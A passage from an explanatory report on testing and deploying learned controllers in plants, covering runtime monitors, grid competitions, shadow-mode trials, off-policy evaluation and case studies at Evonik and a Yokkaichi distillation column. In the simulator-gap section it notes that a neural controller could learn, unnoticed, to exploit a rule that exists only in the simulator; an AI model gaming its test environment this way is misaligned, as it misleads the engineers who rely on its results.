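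The results also depended on the pass mark. The simulator's built-in score allowed an error of 25° and counted rotation after the controller had handed back control. By that score, the best pair of thresholds had a 54.2% success rate. Under the stricter test, no trial with that pair completed the turn, because the controller typically stopped at 158° and the car coasted the rest of the way.

Running every combination takes many more trials as conditions multiply, so Chandra Shekar and colleagues tried a search that starts at the extremes and follows the boundary between passing and failing. It needed 631 trials and found 181 of the 195 successes, but it missed two small regions where the controller occasionally worked. In a plant, this kind of search could also miss a small region of failure surrounded by safe conditions, which is the dangerous case.

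### How often the monitor stepped in

Phan and colleagues tested their Neural Simplex design on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs from random starting points, the monitor switched control from the network to the backup controller in 456 (4.6%). The backup then drove for about 16 seconds on average, longer than the average test run with the network alone, which lasted 14 seconds.

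The network improved as it retrained during the takeovers. The researchers tested it from 1,000 starting points without the monitor's intervention. Before retraining, it reached the target in 865 runs and proposed an unrecoverable command in 100. After about 71,000 updates, it reached the target in 970 and proposed an unrecoverable command in 8. Partway through, after 20,000 updates, its average score was slightly worse than at the start because it ran out of time more often, even though it proposed fewer unrecoverable commands.

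Their simulated artificial pancreas, which doses insulin for people with diabetes, is a harder case because its backup can only stop the pump and cannot remove insulin already given. The researchers deliberately undertrained the network. The monitor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. Since the network retrained only after an intervention, it did not change during those 9,600 runs. By the rule of three, the chance of an intervention was at most about one in 3,200 per run, but only for simulated patients like those in the test.

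For the microgrid, Damare and colleagues compared their network with a droop controller, a traditional baseline that adjusts voltage in proportion to power. Both controllers started from the same 100 states in each of three configurations.

| Power sources | Time to reach target voltage, network | Time, baseline | Mean error afterwards, network | Mean error, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, connected to the main grid | 67.5 ms | 102.3 ms | 0.11 V | 0.42 V |
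| Solar and diesel | 76.8 ms | 108.8 ms | 0.13 V | 0.51 V |
| Solar, diesel and battery | 81.1 ms | 115.7 ms | 0.15 V | 0.58 V |

The monitor never intervened in these runs, so it did not reduce performance. The attacks on the network's inputs described earlier rarely worked. From 100,000 starting states, they yielded between five and eight altered states per configuration that produced an unrecoverable command. Each one led to a voltage violation when the network ran alone, but none did with the monitor in place. The backup held control for 0.06 seconds or less on average. The low success rate does not make the network safe to run without a monitor, because a single successful attack can cause a violation.

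The network's advantage shrank outside its training conditions. From unfamiliar starting currents in the solar-only configuration, it needed 108.7 ms, slightly more than the baseline had needed from ordinary ones. When the network trained on solar alone controlled the microgrid with both solar and diesel, its mean error was 4.7 times as large as before, about the same as the baseline's. It still reached the target voltage every time. An operator could accept these results as evidence of robustness, but would no longer have a reason to replace the baseline.

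### AI agents that missed a drifting sensor

In November 2026, the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reported on a test at the research institute RISE in which AI agents supervised a timber dryer in a simulated sawmill. The agents could diagnose faults and request actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the tested models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm sounded.

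These agents supervised a process and were not trained feedback controllers that would replace a PID loop. The article names neither the models nor the number of trials, so the result is better evidence that this failure can happen than of how often it does. RISE is responding by giving agents more context, such as a sensor's location and the values plausible there. The test is part of a project that runs until April 2029, according to the page *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability* from Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency.

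A PID loop would not have detected the drift either. If the tank's level sensor drifts by 1 cm an hour, the loop holds the reading at 2.50 m while the true level moves towards a limit, which it reaches in about six days. Comparing the level with the measured flows would hardly help, because the discrepancy is less than 0.1% of the pump's full flow. A second level sensor would reveal the drift. If both sensors are accurate to 2 cm when they work, a difference of more than 4 cm between their readings proves that one is faulty, and the drift would produce that difference within about eight hours. A fair test of supervising agents should therefore include this simple check as a baseline.

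### Power-grid competitions

Researchers have compared learned controllers with engineered ones most often in Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions on simulated transmission grids. Power lines trip when they stay overloaded, and each trip shifts more power onto the other lines. Controllers can reroute power by reconnecting lines at substations, and in some editions they can also adjust generators and storage. The aim is to keep the grid running to the end of each scenario.

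Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, compared learned controllers on a small grid with 14 substations. The best one, which combined a neural network with a search through possible sequences of actions, survived 98.43% of the time steps, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. This shows that the task needs some control, but not that the control has to be learned, because the main results include no optimising or rule-based controller. The figures also come from the peak of each training run, which favours methods whose results fluctuate.

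Competition results are mixed. According to Zetto and colleagues, a search-based controller won in 2022, and the 2023 winners used reinforcement learning with added heuristics. Expert systems without reinforcement learning have also finished in the top three several times.

The latest result comes from the 2026 competition, on a grid with 118 substations and 186 lines. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller entered without any learned decision rule. It uses optimisation and approximate calculations to find promising actions, simulates each one ten minutes ahead, and picks the best. It completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. In 99% of cases it decided in less than 0.77 seconds, with five minutes available.

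Krame Kadurha and colleagues also tried learned components in three roles. One that suggested extra actions brought no detectable improvement, one that ranked actions only matched the hand-written formula, and one that chose actions directly did worse after training than before. As they point out, this is evidence against those particular components, and a better-trained network might do more. Still, anyone who wants to justify a learned controller for this grid now has to show that it beats a strong engineered one.

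### Weak baselines and familiar tests

A learned controller can look good because the baseline is poor. Suppose the town's water demand jumps by 0.03 cubic metres a second. With a Kp of 0.1 and a well-chosen integral gain, the PID loop lets the water level drop by about 22 cm before it recovers. If an engineer halves Kp and adjusts the integral gain to match, the drop is about 44 cm. A learned controller that lets the level drop by 30 cm would beat the sluggish loop by almost a third but lose to the well-tuned one.

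Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran several power-grid controllers on 764 practice scenarios. An existing optimiser, used alone with its published settings, completed 70, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. Most of its failures came from infeasible generator changes. Yet when they removed the same optimiser from their own controller, which simulates every proposal before using it, completions fell from 706 to 631. A researcher who compared a new neural network only with the standalone optimiser could therefore easily claim that the network outperforms optimisation in general.

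*Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) uses stronger baselines. On most grids, it compares its learned controller with an exhaustive search that simulates every candidate action one step ahead. On the 118-substation grid, the baseline is a version of a competition winner limited to switching actions. This limit makes the comparison a fairer test of switching but removes tools that a grid operator would have. For a plant, the baseline should be the existing logic with everything it normally uses, and engineers should put as much effort into tuning it as into training the network.

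The other common fault is to test a controller under the conditions it was trained in. The rover's obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing. Zetto and colleagues kept a tenth of their scenarios for testing, which guards against memorisation, but those scenarios came from the same grid and collection as the training ones. *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco’s Fadhili gas plant*, published by Engineer Live, reports that Yokogawa developed one simulator to train and evaluate its controllers. Such tests can show that a controller has learned its task, but they show little about how it will behave when a pump wears out or a new factory opens.

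Even a separate test set becomes less reliable with repeated use. Krame Kadurha and colleagues ran 33 evaluations of 14 controller versions on the same 208 validation scenarios and kept the features that helped. The controller scored 72.93 on those scenarios and 64.39 on the hidden final set, although it completed five more scenarios in the final set. They have not found the cause of the drop, but selecting features on the validation scenarios may explain part of it. Because the final set was hidden, this selection did not inflate the final score.

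### The gap between simulator and plant

A controller can succeed by exploiting a rule that exists only in the simulator. In the 2026 grid competition, a simulated attacker disconnects lines but cancels its attack on a region if one of its target lines there is already out of service. Krame Kadurha and colleagues therefore kept one such line disconnected in each region whenever conditions allowed. In the practice scenarios, this cut the number of attacks from 2,378 to 62 and raised completions from 679 to 706. A real attacker could choose another line and take advantage of the missing one. The researchers designed this tactic openly and measured its effect, but a neural network could learn a similar trick by trial and error without anyone noticing.

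Simulated physics can be wrong as well. Chandra Shekar and colleagues compared their simulator with two J-turns by a real car in a car park. The car turned by 179.3° and 170.7°, close to the average of 181.6° in accepted simulated trials. However, simulated sideways acceleration reached about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt, and the simulated body rolled only about a tenth as much as the real one. The real car also reached less than half the simulated speed. Both runs took place where the simulator had predicted success, so they support some of the predicted successes but none of the predicted failures. Since tyre forces determine how far a car turns, the predicted boundary between success and failure could be in the wrong place.

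If engineers use the same equations to train the network, design the monitor and run the test, the test will not reveal an error in those equations. Phan and colleagues checked the rover's commands by simulating the rover one step ahead, so a collision-free test in the same simulation would mainly confirm that the software follows the design. Damare and colleagues reduced this problem by deriving the switching condition from one model and testing it in a more detailed one.

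Engineers can find some of these errors by feeding a month of recorded pump flows and demand into the tank simulator and comparing the computed levels with the measured ones. But like the logs used for imitation, these records contain almost no data about the top of the tank. Suppose roof supports reduce the tank's area from 10 to 8 square metres above 3.80 m, and the model omits them. The level there can rise by 6.25 cm in one control period and another 6.25 cm while the pump stops. With the monitor from the earlier example, which switches at a reading of 3.88 m, the water could reach almost 4.03 m, even though the controller had passed every simulated test.

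## Running the learned controller in parallel on a live plant

In shadow mode, the learned controller receives live measurements and computes commands, but only the baseline's commands reach the plant. This exposes the learned controller to real noise, worn equipment and actual demand without letting its mistakes do harm. But because the plant responds only to the baseline, a shadow trial is good evidence of what the learned controller would command in situations the baseline creates, but poor evidence of how the plant would behave if it received those commands.

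### How a shadow trial works

Engineers begin by copying the measurements out of the control system. NAMUR's Open Architecture does this with a side channel added to an existing plant. Pakala and Diedrich (2024) explain in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept* that the architecture's basic recommendation, NE 175, opens access to plant data without changing the existing control structure. The trade magazine CPP compares the channel to a diode because it lets data leave the control system but lets nothing through to the process.

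The one-way connection also blocks the shadow controller's output. A software switch would be cheaper, but someone could set it wrongly. Operators shouldn't see the output either, because they might adjust the plant to match it, and then the log would no longer show what the baseline does on its own.

The two controllers must use data from the same moment. Suppose the tank's level is changing by 5 mm a second and the shadow controller's reading is 10 seconds older than the PID loop's. The readings differ by 5 cm, so even two identical PID loops would disagree by 0.005 cubic metres a second. Wu, Cao and Cao (2025), in *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes*, had this problem with cigarette factory logs whose timestamps were a few seconds apart. They matched each measurement to the nearest timestamp of one chosen variable and interpolated across gaps of up to three points.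 This is convenient for old data, but the nearest reading may come from slightly later, and interpolation always uses a later value. A shadow trial should use only readings that have already arrived, because a live controller has no others.

For every 10-second period, the log stores the measurements, both commands, the time each command was ready and the version of the network. *Silent Testing for Safety Validation of Automated Driving in Field Operation* (Wang, 2021) develops a similar method for cars, in which a virtual automated car receives real sensor data while a person or another system drives. The method uses triggers and a criticality index to select the scenes worth examining. A ring buffer, which continually overwrites its oldest data, can keep the minutes before a trigger without storing the whole drive.

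Next, engineers filter out the small disagreements and group the rest into episodes. For the tank, they might ignore any difference below 0.002 cubic metres a second, because a sensor error of 2 cm changes the PID loop's proportional term by that much. A 30-day trial produces 259,200 pairs of commands. If 3% of them differ by more than the threshold, that leaves 7,776 pairs, which are too many to examine separately. If a typical disagreement lasts five minutes, these pairs form about 260 episodes, which an engineer could review in three working days, spending five minutes on each.

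For each disagreement, an engineer decides whether the learned controller was right, the baseline was right, the difference was harmless or the data were faulty. Hiding which controller gave which command helps, since people who have worked with a PID loop for 20 years may trust it too readily. Engineers should also review a random sample of the agreements, because both controllers can give the same wrong command if a level sensor drifts.

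### Criteria for a single command

A program can check every command against fixed criteria before anyone looks at it. These thresholds are examples for the tank:

| Criterion | Test |
|---|---|
| Within limits | The commanded flow is between 0 and 0.05 cubic metres a second |
| Within rate of change | It differs from the current flow by at most 0.025, the most the pump can change in 10 seconds |
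| On time | It is ready within one second of the measurement |
| Stable under small sensor errors | It changes by at most 0.004 when engineers shift the level reading by 2 cm |
| No worse predicted outcome | In a simulation from the current state, the level stays between 1.12 and 3.88 m and the running cost is no higher than the baseline's |

Engineers can test the network's stability by running it again on slightly altered copies of each measurement. The limit on the change in its output is 0.004, twice the change in the PID loop's proportional term. A network that exceeds this limit may make the pump speed up and slow down in response to noise.

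The predicted outcome is the hardest to judge. If electricity is about to become more expensive, a good controller fills the water tank now, so it uses more electricity than the baseline over the next ten minutes. The simulation has to cover the whole price cycle or assign a value to the stored water.

### Criteria for the whole trial

Agreement with the baseline is a poor target because a controller that perfectly imitated the PID loop would not be worth installing. A controller that saves money by pumping at night has to issue different commands from the PID loop at night. If the operator required 95% agreement, the test could reject the most useful controllers first.

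Before the trial, engineers can write down where they expect the learned controller to disagree with the baseline, and in which direction. If the controller fills a tank, for example, they might expect it to pump more than the baseline before the morning peak and less while electricity is expensive. Any disagreement they didn't predict needs an explanation.

Engineers should average the disagreements, keeping their signs, as well as count them. The network from the replay example, with its constant surplus of 0.002, might never exceed the disagreement threshold, yet even an average surplus of 0.0005 would raise the level by 18 cm an hour. In shadow mode, such a surplus may only mean that the learned controller targets a higher level, so engineers should investigate it but not take it as proof of an error.

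Engineers need to measure coverage separately. They can divide the log by season, demand, pump condition and water level, and report how many hours fall in each group. In a trial with a well-tuned PID loop, the log will contain almost no hours with the water above 3.00 m or below 2.00 m. Faults will also be rare, but engineers can easily simulate them in shadow mode. In the shadow controller's copy of the data, they can freeze the level reading for an hour or delete every tenth message, while the plant continues to run on the correct readings.

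Operators can also apply the runtime monitor's switching condition to each shadow command and count how often the monitor would have intervened. A high count is a clear warning, but a count of zero is weak evidence that the learned controller is safe, because the PID loop keeps the level near 2.50 m and no single command can bring the tank near a limit from there within 10 seconds.

### The missing consequences

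As in replay, the shadow controller receives no feedback from its own commands. Suppose the town draws 0.03 cubic metres a second, the baseline runs the pump at 60% to match, and the learned controller commands 40%. If the pump followed the learned controller, it would deliver 0.01 cubic metres a second less than the town draws, and the level would fall 0.6 m in ten minutes. The log still shows 2.50 m, the level under the baseline, and the learned controller computes its next command from that.

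Two very different controllers could produce this log. One might regulate the level to 2.40 m, speeding the pump up again as the level fell and settling there. The other might not respond to the level at all and might underestimate demand by a third, in which case the tank would reach its lower limit in 25 minutes. Both output 40% at 2.50 m, so even a year of shadow data at this demand would not distinguish them while the baseline holds the level there.

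A good controller can also look bad in a parallel run because its commands don't reach the pump. Suppose the learned controller has an integral term like the PID loop's but a target of 2.60 m. The baseline keeps the level at 2.50 m, so the 10 cm error never disappears and the integral term keeps growing. With gains that suit this tank, the learned controller would command full speed within seven minutes. If it had been controlling the pump, the level would have settled at 2.60 m. The log can also mislead if a network takes its own previous command as an input. Engineers should supply the pump's actual flow instead.

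Sometimes the missing feedback makes little difference. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes how to choose a gain, a single number that adjusts a robot's movements. The researchers first derived the gain in shadow mode, by applying the trained controller to recordings of demonstrations. They then let the controller run for five episodes per task and derived the gain again. The two values differed by at most 0.05, and the success rates were about equal. One number averaged over many recordings is probably much less sensitive to missing feedback than the safety of each command, so this result gives little reassurance about a tank near its limits.

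### Replay with a virtual plant

Engineers can use a model to simulate the effects the shadow controller's commands would have had. For the town's water tank, they run a virtual tank beside the real one, give it the real demand and the shadow controller's pump commands, and feed the resulting level back to the shadow controller. This works well because the town's demand doesn't depend on the water level. The method suits driving less well because other drivers react to the car, and the sensors record the road from the real car's position. Wang addresses the sensor problem by transforming the detected objects into the virtual car's coordinates. Wang also limits how long each virtual car runs before a new one starts from the real car's state.

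The virtual tank also needs to be reset periodically, because metering errors accumulate in its level. If the demand meter reads 1% too high at 0.03 cubic metres a second, the virtual level drifts 11 cm too low every hour. To keep this error below 10 cm, engineers would have to reset the tank about every 55 minutes. But a controller that fills the tank overnight needs hours to do so, so hourly resets would hide most of its strategy, while less frequent resets would make the level less accurate.

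Wu and colleagues tested a model predictive controller that regulates the moisture and temperature of tobacco in a rotating drum and keeps updating its model from plant data. They replayed 16 production batches in what they call "advisor mode", although no operator received the advice. At each step, the controller read the logged state, recommended a command and predicted the next state. It then discarded the prediction and read the next logged state, so no prediction extended beyond one step.

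They compared the results using the process capability index

Cpk = min[(USL − μ) / 3σ, (μ − LSL) / 3σ]

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a quality measure, and USL and LSL are its upper and lower limits. A higher value means the product stays more comfortably within the limits, and 1.33 is a common benchmark. For the moisture of the finished tobacco, the historical median was well below 1. The predicted values were better for moisture and for both temperatures.

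A higher Cpk in the model's predictions is weak evidence that the tobacco would have been better. The historical σ includes random disturbances, but the model's next-state predictions leave out any variation it cannot predict. If half of the real variance were unpredictable from one step to the next, Cpk would rise by up to 41% even if the controller repeated every historical command. A fairer comparison would also run the historical commands through the model.

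The controller's own model produced the predictions, so an error in the model could affect both the command and its score. The seven inputs also include the moisture of the incoming tobacco, which no controller can set. Wu and colleagues treat all seven alike in the model and the cost function, so part of the predicted gain may come from changes to that moisture.

### Estimating the result from the logs

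Off-policy evaluation needs no model of the plant. It estimates how a new controller would have performed from the logs of an old one, by giving more weight to the occasions on which the old one happened to do what the new one would do. The simplest version, importance sampling, estimates the average result as

V = (1/n) Σ [π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)] rᵢ

where n is the number of logged decisions, xᵢ the state, aᵢ the command the plant received and rᵢ the result, such as the cost of electricity. The old controller gives that command with probability π₀ and the new one with probability π.

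Suppose that in one state the old controller runs the pump at 60% nine times out of ten and at 40% otherwise, while the learned controller always chooses 40%. Of 100 logged decisions in that state, about ten used 40%. Each of those gets a weight of 10, which is the learned controller's probability of choosing 40% (1) divided by the old controller's (0.1). The other 90 get a weight of zero, so the estimate is roughly the average result of the ten.

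The method fails if the baseline always chooses 60%. Every logged decision gets a weight of zero, so the estimated electricity cost is zero whatever the true cost would have been. This violates the condition, stated in *Breaking Determinism* (2025), that the baseline must have some chance of giving every command the learned controller might give. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that the log contains no information about the results of actions the baseline never took. Checking the average weight helps to detect this problem, because it should be about 1 and in this example it is zero.

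Much of the research on this problem comes from advertising and recommendation systems. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives a toy example with three items to rank, in which the condition for ordinary importance sampling fails in five of six cases. Its solution uses weights based on users' clicks, which have no equivalent in a water tank. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) borrows data from other domains. For a waterworks, that might mean logs from towns with different controllers, which would help only if the tanks are similar enough. Another common remedy is to leave out the situations the log doesn't cover, which are often the ones in which a learned controller would do something new. *DOLCE* (2025) points out that leaving them out changes which population the estimate describes.

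A PID loop's log can show different commands at the same water level because of the integral term. That term is high when demand has been high, so comparing those periods mostly compares different demands. Operators' manual overrides have a similar problem, since an operator may have acted on a phone call that isn't in the data. *Case-based off-policy policy evaluation using prototype learning* (2021) notes that the assumption of no hidden factors can't be tested, and that judging the estimate may require an expert.

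The operator could add random variation on purpose. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) considers varying a live system's settings by a small percentage either way. In the tank, varying a 60% command between 57% and 63% would move the level by at most 1.5 mm in 10 seconds. This is safe and disturbs the tank little, but the log would still have no data on commands outside that range, such as 40%.

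Long sequences are harder still, because the weight of a sequence is the product of the weights of its steps. Ten minutes of tank control takes 60 commands. Even if the baseline had a 50% chance of matching the learned controller at each step, only about one ten-minute record in a billion billion would match throughout.

### Short supervised trials

Engineers can see the consequences directly by letting the learned controller run the pump for a few minutes while one of them watches. They can limit the risk by keeping its command within 0.01 cubic metres a second of what the PID loop would command. If the learned controller pumps too little, the level falls, and the PID loop's command rises by 0.01 cubic metres a second for every 10 cm. Once the level has fallen 10 cm, even the lowest permitted command matches the demand, so the level stops falling.

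Wu and colleagues used a similar limit in their replay, where the controller could usually change each input by no more than 10% of its historical value. Under such a limit, the tank's controller could not fill the tank overnight, so the trial would not test the strategy that might justify installing the controller. Ten minutes is also too short to reveal slow drift or wear.

### Handing over only where the learned controller seems better

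Gassert and Althoff (2024), in *Stepping Out of the Shadows*, propose a method that combines training with gradual handover. They call it shadow mode, although some of the learned controller's commands do reach the plant. At every step, both controllers propose a command. A second network estimates the value Q of each, meaning the total reward from that step onwards, and the system chooses by the rule

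use a_learned if Q(s, a_learned) > Q(s, a_baseline), otherwise use a_baseline

where s is the state. In another version, the learned controller outputs an extra number and acts whenever this exceeds a threshold.

Gassert and Althoff tested both versions in a simulation where a point had to cross a square to reach a goal. A line-shaped obstacle appeared in 95% of scenarios. The baseline moved straight towards the goal and got stuck if the obstacle was in the way. A learned controller that received a reward only at the goal failed to learn the task by itself. With the handover rule, it learned to act mainly behind the obstacle. The combination outperformed the baseline while still using the baseline's command in over 90% of steps.

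This rule keeps the engineered logic wherever it already works well, but it does not protect against a wrong estimate of Q. Suppose the learned command is worse than the baseline's by one unit in each of 1,000 states, and the estimated difference has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. The rule would then wrongly hand about 160 of those states to the learned controller. Errors are most likely for commands that the baseline never gives, because the log contains no results for them.

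Gassert and Althoff report that early in training, the Q-value rule used more of the learned controller's commands than the threshold version did, because the value network was randomly initialized. This did no harm in their simulation, where a move into the obstacle left the point where it was. In a plant, the rule would give the learned controller more control before anyone had reason to trust it.

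The rule also treats safety as part of the reward. If the penalty for an overflow is too small, or the value network was never trained on one, the controller can risk an overflow to get cheaper electricity. The results come from five training runs per method on this one task, so they show that the idea can work but provide very little evidence about safety. A plant would need a separate monitor that can overrule the choice. Operators could also require a clear margin in Q before each handover and freeze both networks before the system goes into service.

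### Smooth transfer

When two controllers take turns, the changeover must not cause a jolt. The PID loop makes this harder because its integral term keeps adding up errors while another controller runs the pump, which is called integral wind-up.

Suppose the town draws 0.03 cubic metres a second and the learned controller has held the level at 2.20 m for half an hour. The waiting PID loop has a setpoint of 2.50 m. With an integral gain of 0.00025, which suits this tank, its integral term grows from 0.03 to 0.165 cubic metres a second, more than three times what the pump can deliver. When the loop takes over, it runs the pump at full speed until long after the level has passed 2.50 m.

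Engineers avoid this by starting the loop from the current pump flow, as mentioned earlier, which means setting the integral term to

I = u − Kp · e

Here u is 0.03, Kp is 0.1 and the error e is 0.30 m, so the integral term I is zero. The pump's flow doesn't change at the transfer, and the loop then gradually brings the level back.

| Integral term at the transfer | First command | Highest level afterwards |
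|---|---|---|
| Wound up to 0.165 | Full speed | About 3.4 m |
| Limited to 0.05 | Full speed | About 2.65 m |
| Matched to the current flow | 0.03, no change | 2.50 m |

In an emergency, however, a smooth transfer would be dangerous. If the monitor switches to the PID loop at 3.88 m with the pump at full speed, the formula gives an integral term of 0.188, and the loop would begin by keeping the pump at full speed. If nobody were drawing water, the tank would overflow in about half a minute. Limiting the integral term to between zero and 0.05, as in the Simplex example, prevents this without affecting the transfer at 2.20 m.

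When control passes from the baseline to the learned controller, engineers should fill the learned controller's memory with recent measurements and the pump's actual flows. They can also phase in its commands over a minute or two, since a routine handover is rarely urgent.

### Advisory mode at Evonik

In advisory mode, the learned system's advice affects the plant whenever an operator accepts it. Evonik Oxeno, which makes chemicals from four-carbon hydrocarbons, uses an advisory system called COMPAS in Marl and Antwerp. One of its uses is separating 1-butene, which takes a lot of energy because the molecules in the mixture are so similar. Such plants often run with a safety margin on product quality, which requires extra steam.

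Evonik reports in *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026) that its engineers built the system by checking a physical simulation against operating data, using it to compute over a million operating scenarios, and training networks to reproduce the results. Historical data alone would have covered only a fraction of the possible plant states. The networks recommend efficient settings within seconds, and a dashboard displays them to the operator, who decides whether to use them.

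According to Evonik, specific steam consumption, the steam used per unit of product, fell by about 6% in the first applications, and CO₂ emissions fell by more than 8.8%. The trade magazine Chemical Processing, citing an October 2026 journal paper by Evonik researchers, reports that average daily steam consumption in the 1-butene process fell by 6% after the dashboard's introduction in late 2024, while the product stayed within specification. Daily steam use and steam use per unit can move in opposite directions. If a column uses 40 tonnes of steam a day regardless of output, plus 0.6 tonnes per tonne of product, cutting output from 100 to 90 tonnes a day lowers daily steam use by 6% but raises steam use per tonne by more than 4%. A fall in both measures would rule out lower output as the whole explanation.

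A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the advice from other possible causes. The composition of the raw material changes constantly, and a mixture that is easier to separate needs less steam. The weather, a cleaned heat exchanger or a repaired valve could also affect steam use. Evonik mentions a sharp rise in energy prices, which would have given operators a reason to save steam even without a dashboard. People also tend to take more care when they know someone is measuring the result.

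Evonik could learn more by hiding the recommendations in randomly chosen weeks and comparing steam use with and without them at similar feed and output. Operators would probably remember some of what they had learned from the dashboard, so this comparison would tend to underestimate its effect. Evonik could also log which recommendations operators accepted. If steam use fell just as much when they ignored the advice, the advice was probably not the cause.

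Even a confirmed saving of 6% would be the combined result of the operators and the dashboard. When an operator rejects a dangerous recommendation, steam use is unaffected, so engineers cannot tell from the average what would happen if the system acted alone. Chemical Processing reports that Evonik is developing automated transfer of the results to the control system. Before using this automated transfer, engineers should examine which recommendations operators rejected and why.

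Evonik's site in Singapore has started a more limited test with the software company Imubit. *Evonik and Imubit launch AI pilot in Singapore* (GlobeNewswire, 2026) says that models trained on plant data will give operators information about a catalyst's remaining life and about trade-offs between output, yield, stability and energy cost. The companies are also establishing performance baselines and measurement methods. Recording the baselines before operators begin to follow the advice could avoid some of the ambiguity in the COMPAS figures. Any further deployment depends on a review of the results and on Evonik's safety procedures. The source is a company press release from the start of the pilot and contains no results.

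### Releasing the controller in stages

Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, recommends a staged release: offline tests, stress tests, replay, shadow mode, a "canary" release and full deployment. In a canary release, a small part of the system receives the new version first. A company with a thousand servers can do this easily, but a waterworks with one tank has to limit the new controller's hours or range of commands instead. It can also add an advisory stage, since it has an operator on duty.

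| Stage | What reaches the pump | Reasons to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow mode | The PID loop's commands | No command breaks a fixed limit, and engineers can explain the disagreements |
| Advisory mode | The operator's settings | Operators rarely reject advice for safety reasons, and accepted advice has the predicted effect |
| Limited closed loop | Learned commands within 0.01 of the PID loop's, with an engineer present | The real level follows the virtual tank's, and transfers are smooth |
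| Wider closed loop | Any command the monitor allows | None, but poor results send the controller back a stage |

Bista distinguishes shadow mode, which is passive, from A/B testing, in which both versions act on the real system. The alternating days in the earlier electricity trial are a form of A/B testing, so they belong in the last two stages.

In the closed-loop stages, the plant also needs a return path for commands from the learned controller. NAMUR's NE 178 covers this with Verification of Request, a function that checks outside values before they enter the core control system. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* describes the recommendation as guidance on administering and operating such systems. Engineers have to test the return path separately, because a shadow trial behind a one-way connection never uses it.

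A retrained network should go back to shadow mode, but engineers can first run the old logs through it in an afternoon and review the cases where its commands differ from the previous version's. If retraining was meant to improve control during the morning peak but also changed the commands at midnight, they can investigate why before the network receives any live data.

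## Trials and deployments in which the learned controller acts

Closed-loop operation lets engineers observe the consequences of the learned controller's actions, which a shadow log does not record. Companies and researchers have published results from chemical plants, a gas plant, data centres and fusion experiments. Most of the results are good, but few come from a comparison with a well-tuned automatic controller.

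### A distillation column in Yokkaichi

The longest published record at a chemical plant comes from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column belonged to the chemical company JSR until ENEOS Materials took over that part of the business in April 2022. It purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances with similar boiling points. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level, or the quality of the product suffers. Waste heat supplies part of the energy and steam supplies the rest, so operators save money by using as much waste heat as possible. Rain and snow make this difficult because they change the outside temperature suddenly.

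Two valves control the balance. In *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story from Yokogawa, the Japanese company that supplied the controller, plant staff recall trying to automate the valves with the plant's control system and with advanced process control (APC), which uses a model of the process to adjust the set points of PID loops. Neither worked well enough, so operators set the valves by hand. They adjusted them about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article.

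The learned controller took over these manual settings. It commands the valves directly instead of working through the set point of a PID loop. Its training algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), is a form of reinforcement learning that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. They tried it in 2019 on a training rig with three water tanks, where it had to regulate the lowest tank while a device randomly disturbed the flow. A test on a simulated vinyl acetate plant followed in 2020.

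Fixed rules limited the learned controller's commands, and the rest of the plant's control logic stayed active, including the alarms, interlocks and emergency shutdown. Operators could also switch the controller off and go back to setting the two valves by hand. Manual control can serve as the fallback here because operators were used to adjusting the valves only every 15 minutes, which would be too slow for the water tank.

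### How the plant admitted the controller

The project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it. They then checked its commands against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong, and against live data. At this stage they asked whether control was stable, whether the product met its specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with the instructions (Yokogawa, 2022). If the engineers found the controller's behaviour hard to explain or its energy benefit unclear, they went back to training.

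The controller then ran in advisory mode for six months, while operators reviewed each recommendation and typed the ones they accepted into the control system. The controller got a direct connection to the valves only after those six months.

This is close to the staged release recommended for software, and the advisory stage was much longer than the first closed-loop trial. But the published criteria are questions without thresholds. The companies have not published how many recommendations the operators rejected, or why. That information would be the best available evidence of what the controller might have done without the operators.

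The closed-loop trial ran for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, and all of the product was fit for sale. Yokogawa reported at the time that "basically, no human intervention was required", and Control Global reported four years later that there was no manual takeover at all. Even with no takeovers, a trial of this length rules out only failure rates above about one every 12 days.

The number of recorded takeovers also depends on who was allowed to intervene. A member of the production team told Yokogawa that operators phoned him several times during the trial to ask whether they could stop the AI, because they were nervous that it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. If they had been free to stop it without asking, the same controller might have finished the trial with several takeovers on record.

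### From trial to routine use

After a maintenance shutdown, the controller went back into service and ran for most of the following year. Outside temperatures varied by about 40°C, and the composition of the feed changed daily. On 30 March 2023 the companies announced that the plant had formally adopted the controller. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, told Yokogawa's 2026 user conference that the controller had operated for more than four years without problems related to the model.

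The plant has used more than one version of the network, and the count of failure-free hours restarts with each new version. If a single frozen network had run for four years without failure, the rule of three would exclude failure rates above about one every 16 months, a great improvement on the 35-day trial. Yokogawa describes a new model "with even higher stability" that began operation in April 2022, after the shutdown. However, Yokogawa (2023) cites as evidence of robustness that the same model could remain in use after the plant was modified during a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old model would still have worked but the engineers replaced it anyway, or if the accounts refer to different shutdowns.

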